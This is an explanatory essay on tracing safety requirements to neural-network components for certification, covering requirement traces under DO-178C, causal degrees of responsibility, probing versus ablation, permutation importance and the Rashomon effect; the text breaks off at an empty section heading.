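# Tracing a property to the parts of a neural network responsible for it: the limits and their effect on certification

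## Networks, properties and requirement traces

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on numbers that an automatic procedure has fitted to examples. Engineers use such programs for tasks that nobody knows how to write down as rules, such as finding pedestrians in a camera image. Testing can show that a trained network finds pedestrians, but not which pixels and which of the perhaps millions of fitted numbers its success depends on. Researchers study this question for its own sake, but it also matters to engineers who build aircraft, cars or spacecraft, because safety standards in those industries expect a written record linking the software to the requirements it fulfils. With conventional software, engineers can link requirements to single functions and even single lines.

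### How a network calculates

A network takes in a list of numbers, its predictors. A predictor might be a temperature reading, or the brightness of one pixel. The predictors go to a first layer of simple units, the neurons. Each neuron multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectifier, max(0, z), which leaves a positive sum alone and turns a negative one into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The activations of the first layer are the inputs of the second, and so on until the last layer gives the output. For layer number *l*,

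a⁽ˡ⁾ = f(W⁽ˡ⁾ a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾)

where a⁽⁰⁾ is the list of predictors, W⁽ˡ⁾ the table of the layer's weights, b⁽ˡ⁾ its biases and f the nonlinear function. The nonlinearity is essential. A weighted sum of weighted sums is only another weighted sum, so without f a hundred layers could do no more than one.

Many recent networks, including the transformers behind large language models, also contain attention heads. For each position in the input, such as a word in a sentence, an attention head uses the activations to calculate how relevant the other positions are, then passes on an average of their contents weighted by that relevance.

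Training sets the weights. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, list what engineers have to supply first. They need a dataset of inputs with the correct outputs attached, for instance street photographs with a box drawn round each pedestrian. They need an architecture, meaning the kind and order of the layers. And they need a loss function, which turns the network's error into one positive number L. Software then works out how L would change if a weight w rose slightly, and moves w a small step the other way:

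w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

with η as the size of the step. It does this for all the weights at once and repeats the process over the dataset many times. The engineers check the result on examples they have held back, alter the architecture or the settings, train again, and stop when the score meets their target. Throughout, as Aravantinos and Diehl point out, training leaves the program code alone and changes only values in memory. The loss function, in which the engineers wrote down what counts as an error, does not go into the finished product.

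Weights, neurons, attention heads and layers are components of the network. A direction in activation space, meaning a fixed weighted combination of several neurons' activations, also counts as a component.

### A property belongs to the whole function

A property is something the network does, or has to do, over a stated range of inputs. A very small network shows how this differs from a component. Give it two predictors, x₁ and x₂, and two neurons:

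h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
output = h₁ + h₂

The network calculates the distance between its two inputs for any pair of numbers. For inputs 5 and 3, the activations are 2 and 0, and the output is 2. For inputs 3 and 5, the activations are 0 and 2, and the output is again 2.

Neither neuron calculates a distance. The network's output stays the same when the inputs are swapped, but neither neuron has this symmetry. For example, changing the input from (5, 3) to (3, 5) changes h₁ from 2 to 0. For (5, 3), the entire output comes through h₁, and h₂ contributes nothing. But without h₂, the network would output 0 whenever x₂ is larger than x₁. So even with two neurons, the part that produces a particular output can differ from the parts that the general property depends on.

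The property also does not determine the weights. Doubling both weights going into h₁ and halving the weight coming out of it leaves every output unchanged, so knowing what the network does is not enough to tell which version is in use.

Detecting pedestrians is a property in the same sense, but it is less precisely defined. Engineers have to specify its range (for example, whether it covers daylight, rain and people in wheelchairs) and usually have to state it as a rate. Aravantinos and Diehl remark that nobody can expect a network to pass 100 percent of its tests, since networks are imperfect at the tasks that call for them. The requirement therefore concerns the network's behaviour over a large population of images, while an engineer looking inside the network can point only to individual weights and activations.

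### Requirements, code and the links between them

In conventional software, engineers write the requirement first and then break it down until each part is simple enough to program. DO-178C, the main guidance document for aircraft software, distinguishes two levels of requirement. High-level requirements describe the software's intended behaviour at its boundary with the rest of the system, as George Romanski explains in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*. They need not reflect how the program is built, but low-level requirements do. Aravantinos and Diehl quote DO-178C's definition of low-level requirements as those "from which Source Code can be directly implemented without further information". Deriving low-level requirements from high-level ones involves design, because engineers have to decide how to divide up the program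 before they can divide up a requirement.

A thermostat makes a convenient example. In June 2009 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) published a handbook on writing requirements that works through the thermostat of an infant incubator. The high-level requirement, in plain words, is that the thermostat shall keep the air temperature within the range the nurse has set. The handbook's detailed rules for switching the heater come to five:

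1. In normal operation, if the temperature is below the lower limit, the heat is on.
2. In normal operation, if it is above the upper limit, the heat is off.
3. While the thermostat is starting up, the heat is off.
4. In normal operation, if the temperature is between the limits or equal to one of them, the heat stays as it was.
5. If the thermostat has failed, the heat is off.

The FAA's name for these is detailed system requirements, but they are specific enough to stand in for low-level ones here. A programmer could turn them into a single function, with a comment recording the requirement behind each line:

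```
# Fulfils HLR-1: keep temperature within the set range
def heat_control(mode, temp, lower, upper, previous):
    if mode == "INIT":    return "Off"     # LLR-3
    if mode == "FAILED":  return "Off"     # LLR-5
    if temp < lower:      return "On"      # LLR-1
    if temp > upper:      return "Off"     # LLR-2
    return previous                        # LLR-4
```

Aravantinos and Diehl describe the typical trace as a requirement's identifier in a comment above a function, which engineers usually put there by hand. Larger projects also keep a table with a row for each requirement and columns for its design element, code and test.

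The links run in both directions. A reader can trace rule 5 to the line that deals with a failed thermostat. The last line returns the previous value, which looks odd on its own, but a reader can trace it back to rule 4 and the FAA's explanation that an incubator that is warming up should keep heating until it reaches the upper limit. Single numbers can also have a recorded reason. The handbook allows six seconds for the heater to switch because a closed incubator warms or cools by at most 1°F a minute, so the temperature drifts by at most 0.1°F, the accuracy of the sensor, in that time.

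### What the links are for

Suppose the programmer had forgotten the line that handles a failed thermostat. The function would still run and pass any test that covered only normal operation. But if the thermostat failed, the function would go on to compare temperatures and might switch on the heat. Checking the links would reveal the mistake without running anything, because LLR-5 would not be linked to any code.

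The opposite check starts from the code. Suppose someone had added a line that turns on the heat during start-up, to warm the incubator sooner. No requirement justifies it, and rule 3 forbids it. NASA's *SWE-052*, a rule that makes project managers responsible for maintaining two-way links, calls a design element without a parent requirement an "orphan". The project team has to decide whether it needs the orphan and, if so, write the missing requirement. According to NASA, the links also show which parts of the design, code and tests a revised requirement affects.

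Requirement traces help an assessor review software they did not write. The assessor can follow a requirement to the code and the tests, but must still judge whether the connection is convincing. Aravantinos and Diehl openly describe a trace as a pragmatic substitute for a proper argument. It records that an engineer thought a piece of code was justified, and having to record this forces engineers to think about it. Adding an identifier to a comment is easy, but it takes more work to make sure that every requirement has code and that all code has either a requirement or an acknowledged design decision behind it.

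Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate '78*, show how much depends on these links in aviation. Working for NASA with FAA sponsorship, they rewrote DO-178C as an explicit argument, asking at every step what supports the claim that the software is acceptably safe. DO-178C grades software from Level A, where a fault could have the worst effect on the aircraft, down to Level E, which has no objectives. At Level D, the argument needs high-level requirements that are traceable to the system's requirements, and evidence that the finished program satisfies them. From Level C upwards, DO-178C adds objectives for low-level requirements. Holloway and Graydon put these in a separate argument about how much confidence the evidence deserves, while their main argument still connects the finished program directly to the high-level requirements. At Levels C and D, the trace records are part of the evidence.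 Holloway and Graydon also found that for many steps neither DO-178C nor its companion document explains why the listed evidence is enough. They did not add reasons where they found none, so their version of the argument often just asserts that meeting the objectives is enough.

There is some evidence that traces improve software. In a short paper from a research meeting, collected in *Grand Challenges of Traceability* (Antoniol, Cleland-Huang and colleagues, 2017), Patrick Mäder summarises an experiment in which 71 people carried out real programming tasks on two existing projects, with traces for only half of the tasks. With traces they worked 24 percent faster on average and produced 50 percent more correct solutions. A follow-up on 24 open-source projects examined whether the completeness of a component's traces was related to its number of defects, and Mäder reports a significant effect.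 Neither study measured safety. The experiment is stronger evidence than the follow-up, because teams that keep good traces may well be careful in other ways too.

In practice, trace links are often incomplete and inaccurate, even in safety-critical systems, according to *Semantically Enhanced Software Traceability Using Deep Learning Techniques* (2018), which proposes a neural network to help create them. A fair comparison with neural networks therefore can't assume that every line of ordinary code has a sound justification on file. But when the link for a line of the thermostat function is missing, an engineer can read the line, work out what it does and add the link.

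### Where a trace into a network could end

A pedestrian detector also has program code, which engineers can trace in the usual way, but this is of limited use because the code only specifies how to multiply activations by weights. The same code with other weights might recognise bicycles. The network detects pedestrians because of its weights, which no engineer wrote and for which no one drew up a list like the thermostat's five rules.

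In the collection by Antoniol and colleagues, Markus Borg, Cristofer Englund and Boris Durán, then at the Swedish research institute RISE, considered how to trace a self-driving car's safety requirements to a neural network. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, a carmaker has to show that the finished car satisfies all its safety requirements. One might be that the car stops for pedestrians who are crossing, and the carmaker might trace it to an image-recognition network. Such a network often has hundreds of millions of weights. Reviewers can't read it as they would read code, and nobody can test it exhaustively. Borg and colleagues asked whether the trace links must point to specific parts of the network or could point to the training examples, such as a set of one million images of crossing pedestrians in varied traffic.

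Borg, Englund and Durán named three places where a trace might end:

- A "safety cage" around the network, that is, conventional software that keeps the network's outputs within safe limits. Engineers can trace such software like any other, but the link stops at the network's edge and the network itself stays opaque.
- The inside of a model of the network that people can interpret. This comes closest to the classical idea. It assumes that such a model exists, and that it matches what the network really calculates.
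- The examples used to train and test the network. Engineers can list these and check them against the requirement. An image of a pedestrian in the training set is a reason to expect that the network will detect pedestrians, which is some way from showing that it does or how.

The three researchers did not choose between these. Their paper announced a literature review and discussions with people in the car industry, and is best read as an early, clear statement of the problem. The following year, Aravantinos and Diehl proposed substitutes for the classical links in a preprint that the safety conference SAFECOMP rejected in 2019.

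To link "stop for crossing pedestrians" to a particular neuron or group of weights is to claim that this part of the network is responsible for the behaviour. An engineer can check such a claim about a line of the thermostat function by reading it, but it is not obvious what the claim means for a neuron, because in the two-neuron network above, which part was responsible depended on whether we considered a single output or the property as a whole.

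## What it means for a part to be responsible for a property

Suppose an engineer reports that one neuron is responsible for detecting pedestrians. The report could mean at least four different things, and an experiment that supports one of them can count against another. Each meaning has its own test:

- The neuron carries information about pedestrians. A researcher tries to tell from its activation alone whether the image contains one.
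- The output needs the neuron. The researcher removes the neuron's contribution, leaves everything else alone and checks whether the output changes. Researchers call such a removal an ablation, and the simplest kind sets the activation to zero.
- The neuron suffices for the output. The researcher disables all the components under study, restores this one alone and checks whether the output comes back.
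- The neuron contributes a share. The researcher measures how far the output falls without it, and checks that the falls for single components add up to the fall when all of them go at once.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, test for necessity and sufficiency by copying activations between a normal run and a run on an altered input. They stress that neither result implies the other, which can be shown with just two hidden units.

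### Two units and three ways to combine them

Hidden units are neurons that lie between the predictors and the output. Take an input for which two of them, h₁ and h₂, both have activation 1. What happens when one drops out depends on how the rest of the network combines them:

| Output | Both units at 1 | One at 1, the other at 0 | Both at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(h₁, h₂) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| min(h₁, h₂) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
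| h₁ + h₂ | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If the output is the maximum of two units that both equal 1, zeroing either unit changes nothing, so neither is necessary. Zeroing both gives 0, and restoring either one returns the output to 1, so each is sufficient. An engineer who ablated one unit at a time would conclude that neither matters, although the output depends only on these two units.

The minimum gives the opposite result. Zeroing either unit takes the output to 0, so each is necessary, but restoring only one leaves the output at 0, so neither is sufficient. Saying that each unit supplies half makes sense only for the sum. A network built from rectifiers can easily compute these functions. For example, the larger of two activations equals h₂ + max(0, h₁ − h₂).

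Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for the same three patterns in GPT-2 small, an early language model, as it completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". They sorted the connections between components into AND gates, which behave like the minimum, OR gates, which behave like the maximum, and ADDER gates, which behave like the sum. Then they cut one or two connections leading into the same component. One cut did about as much damage as two for AND gates, little damage for OR gates, and far less damage than two for ADDER gates. The OR gates almost always joined components with the same job, which suggests that the components were backups for each other. The sorting relied on swapping activations, so the cuts are not a fully independent check, but they make it hard to dismiss the maximum and minimum as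 patterns that occur only in invented examples.

### Degrees of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern propose a graded measure of responsibility for cases like the maximum. In their example, a candidate wins an election 11–0. No single vote made the difference, yet it would be odd to say that no voter had any part in the victory. If five of the supporters had voted the other way, the result would have been 6–5, and any one of the remaining six could have changed the winner by switching too.

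In a network, a component is critical if changing it alone changes the outcome. If it is not critical, look for a set of other components with two features: changing the set alone leaves the outcome as it was, and changing the set together with the component reverses it. Let k be the size of the smallest such set. Then

degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

A critical component has k = 0 and degree 1. If no set of changes would make a component critical, its degree is 0. Each voter in the 11–0 election has degree 1/6, because five other votes have to change before that voter's becomes critical. With the maximum, one other unit has to be removed before h₁ becomes critical, so each unit has degree 1/2. With the minimum, each unit is already critical and has degree 1.

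These degrees need not add up to 1, so they are not shares of responsibility. They add up to 2 for the two units of the minimum and to 11/6 for the eleven voters. Shapley values, a method of attribution, do divide up a total, but they measure something different.

The definition also requires a yes-or-no outcome, but most networks calculate with graded numbers, so someone has to set a threshold. For the sum h₁ + h₂ = 2, if the outcome is "at least 1", it still holds if either unit is removed, and each unit has degree 1/2. If the outcome is "at least 2", each has degree 1.

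The result also depends on the choice of parts. Chockler and Halpern discuss two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first. In a model that records only who threw, both throws are causes of the bottle breaking. If the model also records whose rock hit the bottle, only Suzy's throw is a cause. Similarly, if an engineer treats h₁ and h₂ as one component, that component has degree of responsibility 1 for the maximum, whereas h₁ and h₂ each had 1/2 as separate parts.

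*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research in the social sciences, describes responsibility as a "degree of necessity". In experiments it reports, this definition predicted how people assign responsibility within a group better than a simple test of whether one person made the difference. This suggests that the definition matches how people ordinarily use the word, at least when they apply it to people. Chockler and Halpern set moral responsibility aside because their definition does not include intentions.

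### Information that the network holds but does not use

To find out whether activations carry a piece of information, researchers usually train a probe. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something about the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, from a trained network's activations. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations carry that information, but the rest of the network may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of information "leftover" from earlier processing.

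In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help the networks choose an answer. Probes could still tell past from present with about 80 percent accuracy, against 50 percent for guessing, and did no better on networks trained with mixed tenses. Much of this accuracy came from the ready-made word representations that the networks started with. With random representations instead, accuracy fell to between 61 and 63 percent, which is still above chance.

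Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, went further and removed the information from BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They trained a probe, deleted the directions it relied on from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until no probe of that kind could beat guessing. Then they measured how well BERT still predicted words. Removing information about detailed parts of speech cut its accuracy from 94 percent to 12. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it only to 56, so most of the damage came from losing that particular information.

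Probes found the start and end of phrases with 85 and 83 percent accuracy, where always giving the more common answer would score about 59 percent. Yet BERT still predicted 94 percent of words correctly after this information was removed. Across the six kinds of information tested, a probe's accuracy had no significant correlation with how important that information was to BERT's predictions, though six is a small sample. BERT could also see the word it was predicting in this experiment. When the word was hidden, as in training, removing phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point. BERT may also have used the information in an earlier layer, as Elazar and colleagues point out.

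More recent experiments have found the same gap between what can be decoded from a network and what the network uses. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained very small transformers to close nested brackets in the right order. A probe could read off how many brackets were open, but on the harder versions of the task, deleting the directions that carried this information had no effect on accuracy. Blocking the single attention link from the closing bracket to its partner lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points, compared with about one point for a random link. However, further interventions suggested that attention uses the deleted directions to find the right bracket, so the deletion result does not show that they are useless.

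Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a much larger language model, Gemma-2-9B, with a probe for whether a statement is true. They split the activations into internal features, meaning patterns that stand for something in the input, and removed some of them while the model answered "True" or "False". Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe relied on flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. Beyond about 96 shared features, removing more partly cancelled the effect, because the additional features pushed the output the other way. A component's share of the responsibility can therefore be negative.

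A component may be responsible for a property even if probes can barely read that property from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) concerns networks that count the objects in an image, a task closer to pedestrian detection than grammar is. In the middle layers, activations at the objects' positions affected the predicted count, but probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the same positions, but those activations no longer affected the answer. An engineer using only probes to find the counting components would have looked in the wrong layer.

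### From one output to a property

A sound result about one output does not by itself establish a result about a property. In the earlier example of the maximum, an output of 1 could mean that the network reports a pedestrian. In a test with 100 images of pedestrians, 98 activate both units, and the other two, taken at night, activate only h₁. The network reports a pedestrian in all 100.

On each of the 98 images, h₁ and h₂ both have a degree of responsibility of 1/2. On the two night images, h₁ has degree 1 and h₂ has degree 0. Averaged over all 100 images, the degrees are 0.51 for h₁ and 0.49 for h₂, which makes the two units look nearly equally responsible.

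The same definition can be applied to the requirement itself. If the network has to find all 100 pedestrians, h₁ is critical and has degree 1. Removing h₂ makes no difference while h₁ is in place, and once h₁ is removed the network has already failed, so h₂ has degree 0 even though it helped with 98 images. If the network only has to find 95, it can lose either unit but not both, so each has degree 1/2. Changing the required rate therefore changes both units' degrees of responsibility, even though the network and the images stay the same.

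A property can also have no single responsible unit even when every output has one. Suppose a network has 100 units, each of which detects one of the 100 images and nothing else. Each unit is critical for its own image. If the requirement is again 95 detections, the network can lose any five units and still meet it, so each unit has degree 1/6 for the requirement, like each voter in the 11–0 election.

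Chockler and Halpern average responsibility over situations and call the result the degree of blame. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, only one rifle holds live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The one with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10. The degree of blame was designed for people who are unsure of the facts, but averaging over images uses the same arithmetic, with the frequency of each kind of image in place of the marksmen's uncertainty. The result describes a typical image, and a rare kind of image hardly affects it, even if the requirement depends on that kind.

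Responsibility for a whole property can still have an exact meaning. In *What Causes a System to Satisfy a Specification?*, Chockler, Halpern and Kupferman define it for systems with a finite number of states. They compare five states in one small system, where the specification is that a grant eventually follows every request. One state has a degree of responsibility of 1, three have 1/3 and one has 0. These degrees cover every path the system could take, so they require no averaging.

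This is hard to do for a pedestrian detector, for two reasons. The specification for requests and grants is a formula that is either true or false of the system, but nobody has a formula for what a pedestrian looks like, so engineers have to rely on a sample of images. The calculation also grows quickly. The obvious way to find out whether one component out of a thousand has a degree of responsibility of at least 1/3 is to test it together with up to two of the others, which means about half a million pairs. For a network, the engineer would have to run the whole sample for each pair.

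Which parts count as responsible also depends on the sample of inputs. A requirement for a pedestrian detector will also limit false alarms, and a neuron that keeps the output at 0 for lampposts may make no difference on any image with a pedestrian. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that results from swapping activations hold only for the kind of inputs tested.

### Choosing a sense

Nothing in the network makes one of these senses the true meaning of "responsible". People make claims of responsibility for a purpose, and the purpose decides which test is relevant. This answers a sceptic who could object that, without a single true meaning, such claims are empty, or that an engineer can run every test and report whichever came out well.

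If the worry is that a speech model stores the speaker's identity, what matters is whether a probe can recover it. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) is otherwise critical of this kind of probing, but accepts that it can be indispensable here. Someone could extract the private information whether or not the network ever uses it. For someone looking for weak points, necessity matters more. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes software for examining networks that score other models' answers, recommends one test for finding "which components must be intact" and another for finding "which components alone flip the call".

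Different purposes can also call for conflicting degrees of responsibility. Chockler and colleagues note that a designer who wants a fault-tolerant system may require that no part has a degree above 1/3, so that each has at least two backups. Someone who wants to link a requirement to one part of the network would prefer that part to have degree 1, because backups make it harder to credit any single component.

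The reply answers the charge of emptiness, but it does not guarantee that any component will pass the chosen test. If the purpose requires a single unit that is necessary for the output, the maximum has no such unit.

In the incubator thermostat, the line for rule 5, which covers a failed thermostat, is necessary for that rule, as the example of the forgotten line showed. It is also sufficient, because with that line alone a failed thermostat would still return "Off" at every temperature. Not every output depends on it, though, because above the upper limit another line would have turned the heat off anyway. For a requirement trace to make an equally strong claim about a neuron, tests over the whole range of inputs that the requirement covers would have to show that the neuron is both necessary and sufficient for the requirement.

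## Why the importance of an input predictor is often undetermined

Predictors can be hard to credit, although they ought to be easier than neurons because engineers choose them, know what each one measures and can change them without looking inside the network. The usual method is feature importance, a score for how much a model's performance over a dataset depends on each predictor. But predictors often overlap. For example, two sensors may measure the same thing, and neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have nearly the same brightness. Several models can then be equally accurate while using the overlapping predictors in quite different ways, and the data give no reason to prefer one way over another.

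### Four models without errors

Suppose two sensors measure the same quantity, and their readings, x₁ and x₂, are equal in every row of the data. The readings have mean 0 and variance 1, and the correct output is 2x₁. The models 2x₁, 2x₂, x₁ + x₂ and 11x₁ − 9x₂ all give the correct output for every row.

A common way to compare predictors is permutation importance, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001. To score x₁, an analyst shuffles the x₁ column so that each row receives the x₁ value of a random row, leaves the other columns alone and measures how much the average loss rises. For a model f, a loss L and N rows with correct outputs yᵢ,

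importance of xⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ [ L(yᵢ, f(row i with xⱼ shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(row i)) ]

If a model multiplies x₁ by a weight w, the shuffle changes its output by w(x₁′ − x₁), where x₁′ is the value from the other row. The two values are independent and each has variance 1, so (x₁′ − x₁)² averages 2 and the mean squared error rises by 2w². *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) proves a general version of this formula for linear models fitted by least squares. The table below shows the score this formula gives each of the four models. The last column shows each model's output when x₁ = 1 but the second sensor has failed and reads 0. The correct output is still 2.

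| Model | Rise in error, x₁ shuffled | Rise in error, x₂ shuffled | Output for x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| 2x₂ | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 11x₁ − 9x₂ | 242 | 162 | 11 |

An analyst could conclude that only x₁ matters, that it doesn't matter at all, or that both sensors matter enormously, depending on which of these faultless models they examined. The difference is also a safety problem, because the models behave differently when a sensor fails, and tests on data in which the sensors agree can't reveal this. If the second sensor goes dead, only the first model is still right, and the last is wrong by a factor of more than five. If the first sensor goes dead instead, with x₂ = 1, the models output 0, 2, 1 and −9.

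Training also gives no good reason to prefer one of the models, because the one it produces depends on the starting weights. The training rule changes each weight in proportion to ∂L/∂w, which is always the same for both weights because x₁ = x₂, so the difference between them stays fixed. Starting weights of (1, −1) become (2, 0), (0, 0) become (1, 1), and (10, −10) become (11, −9). Engineers normally start from small random weights, so the last case is extreme, but how much the model depends on each sensor is still partly a result of that random draw.

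If an analyst shuffles both columns together, so that each row gets an intact pair from another row, the error rises by 8 in all four models. The data therefore show that the models depend on the pair, and only the division of credit between the two columns is undetermined.

### Testing on rows that never occur

Shuffling one of two correlated columns creates rows unlike any in the data. Hooker and Mentch give the example of a model that takes in a person's sex and whether they are pregnant. Shuffling the pregnancy column means testing the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) gives other examples of impossible combinations, such as retired children and people who finished school before they were born. In the example with two sensors, every real row lies on the line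 x₁ = x₂, where the four models give identical outputs. Shuffling scatters the rows over the whole plane, and the models' importance scores differ only because their outputs differ away from that line.

Permutation importance can rank predictors in the wrong order when the model is a neural network. Hooker and Mentch simulated data with ten predictors of known weight, then trained small networks and random forests (collections of decision trees) on 2,000 rows. When all the predictors were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, it ranked them too high for both kinds of model, above three other predictors with the same true weight and often above one with a larger weight. For linear models, the ranking remained correct.

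A simpler simulation by Hooker and Mentch suggests why this happens. They trained 100 networks on data where only x₁ affected the output and x₂ was merely correlated with x₁. The networks' outputs were similar near the data but varied widely further away, where training had not constrained them. Shuffling x₂ produces inputs far from the data, so the network's output changes and x₂ looks important.

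Conditional permutation importance avoids the impossible rows. Instead of taking x₁ from a random row, the analyst draws it from the values that x₁ could have given the other predictors in the same row. For a linear model with weight w, the score becomes

2w² · (variance of x₁ once the other predictors are known)

This measures what x₁ adds beyond the rest. For the two sensors the remaining variance is 0, so both predictors score 0 in all four models, although each model's output depends entirely on them. If the readings were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.95, the remaining variance would be 1 − 0.95², or about 0.1, and x₁ would score about 0.2 instead of 2 in the model x₁ + x₂. Deleting x₁ and training a new model gives a similar result, because the new model can use x₂ instead.

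The conditional score also needs an extra model of how each predictor depends on the others. Borgonovo and colleagues transform every predictor to be normally distributed, predict the one being scored from the others, shuffle only the part that the prediction misses, and transform the result back. They prove that the new rows follow the same distribution as the real ones if the dependence between predictors is a Gaussian copula. That may be a reasonable assumption for a table of measurements. For a street photograph, someone would have to describe how a pixel depends on all the others, and the pixel's score would usually be close to 0 because its neighbours nearly determine it.

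### How far importance can vary among good models

Breiman also gave a name to the coexistence of many good models. He called it the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four witnesses describe the same encounter differently. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned it into something an analyst can calculate. They choose a class of models F, a reference model and a tolerance ε, and collect every model that is nearly as accurate as the reference:

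R(ε) = { f in F : expected loss of f ≤ expected loss of the reference + ε }

Fisher and colleagues then report the lowest and highest importance of a predictor across this set, which they call model class reliance. They measure importance by dividing the loss after shuffling the predictor by the loss before, so 1 means no reliance and 2 means the loss doubles. This ratio is undefined for a model without errors, so for the two sensors we have to use the difference between the losses instead.

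For the two sensors, every model of the form wx₁ + (2 − w)x₂ is exact, and the importance of x₁ is 2w², which can be anything from 0 upwards. Real sensors never agree perfectly, but the importance can be poorly determined even when they differ slightly. With a correlation of 0.999, only 2x₁ is exact, but the other three models have mean squared errors of just 0.008, 0.002 and 0.162 for an output with a variance of 4. An engineer who accepts an extra error of 0.01 would accept any w between about −0.24 and 4.24, so the importance of x₁ could be anywhere from 0 to about 36.

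A narrow range is informative, however. If even the lowest value is high, every good model in the class relies on the predictor, and the finding does not depend on which of them the analyst trained.

Nobody can calculate the whole range of importance for neural networks. Fisher and colleagues called this an open problem in 2018, and Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, still describe finding the full set of good networks as generally intractable. *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) lists the classes of model for which researchers can now find or approximate the full set of good models. Most are simple, such as decision trees and risk scores, but one is a kind of neural network that classifies images by comparing parts of them with stored prototypes.

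The best single decision tree can rank predictors very differently from a large set of trees that are nearly as good. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares the best tree's ranking with one based on at least 10,000 nearly optimal trees. It measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was about 0.7 on several datasets but 0.02 and −0.22 on two others, where the best tree's ranking was useless as a guide to the larger set. Using 100 trees instead of one raised those two values to 0.59 and 0.64, which suggests that even a modest sample of good models is much better than one.

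### The same training with a different random seed

For deep networks, researchers can only use such samples. They train the same network repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other chance elements of training. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues did this for vision, language and medical models in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that perform equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Their main concern was that such models can behave very differently on other data.

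One of their examples is a real case like that of the two sensors. Some models predict a medical trait from a person's genetic variants, many of which nearly always occur together. Researchers usually sort these variants into clusters and keep one from each as a predictor. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear models of pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection of variants from the clusters. Accuracy hardly varied between models for British participants, who resembled the training data, but varied far more for non-British participants. A model's rank in one group was only weakly correlated with its rank in the other (0.135).

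Fifty image classifiers that differed only in their random seed averaged 75.9 percent accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points.

The language experiment directly measured how much models relied on associations between gender and profession. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT to judge how similar two sentences are, then had them compare sentences such as "a doctor is walking" with the same sentences about a man or a woman. The scores correlated strongly with the share of women in each profession in some versions (0.7) and only weakly in others (0.3). The strength of this correlation had little relation to a version's accuracy on the main task.

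In the medical experiment, networks predicted kidney injury from hospital records. The time of a blood test reflects hospital routine more than the state of the patient's kidneys. When D'Amour and colleagues shifted the recorded times and removed tests that were not directly relevant, the networks became less accurate, some much more than others. The risk estimates of two networks that differed only in their seed changed by very different amounts. Yet a network trained without timestamps was just as accurate on the ordinary test data, so the task did not require them.

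More recent studies have compared the importance of individual predictors across networks using attribution methods, which divide one output among the predictors instead of scoring a whole dataset. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict a car's actions, such as steering left or driving slowly, from the positions and movements of objects in a scene. Of 116 graph neural networks, a type of network that works on linked objects, they kept the 32 whose performance was at least 95 percent of the best. They then measured how closely the networks' importance rankings of about 45 predictors agreed, from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. The average was 0.07, or 0.14 for correct predictions only. For 100 models built from decision trees, the figures were 0.32 and 0.40.

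These numbers probably overstate the problem. Most of the 45 predictors may hardly matter, in which case their order would be close to random in any model. Agreement was much better on which predictors ranked at the very top. Spieker and colleagues suggest that the ambiguity is inherent in the problem, but the gap between the networks and the tree models implies that the type of model contributes too. They also mention surplus capacity in the networks as a possible cause.

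To separate the sources of randomness, Apicella and colleagues trained sets of 100 small networks in which only the starting weights differed, only the order of the training examples, or only dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the average accuracy in every set was about 86 percent, with a standard deviation of at most half a percentage point. They then compared the predictors with the highest attributions in pairs of networks that gave the same answer for the same input.

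On tables of measurements, different starting weights generally led to the least overlap between these predictors. On images, the effects of the three sources of randomness differed less. Sets with a larger number of nearly optimal networks did not necessarily show less overlap, so the number of good networks does not measure how undetermined a predictor's importance is. Apicella and colleagues also warn that different attributions do not prove that two networks compute their answers differently, which is a separate question about their components.

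### What the model relies on and what the data support

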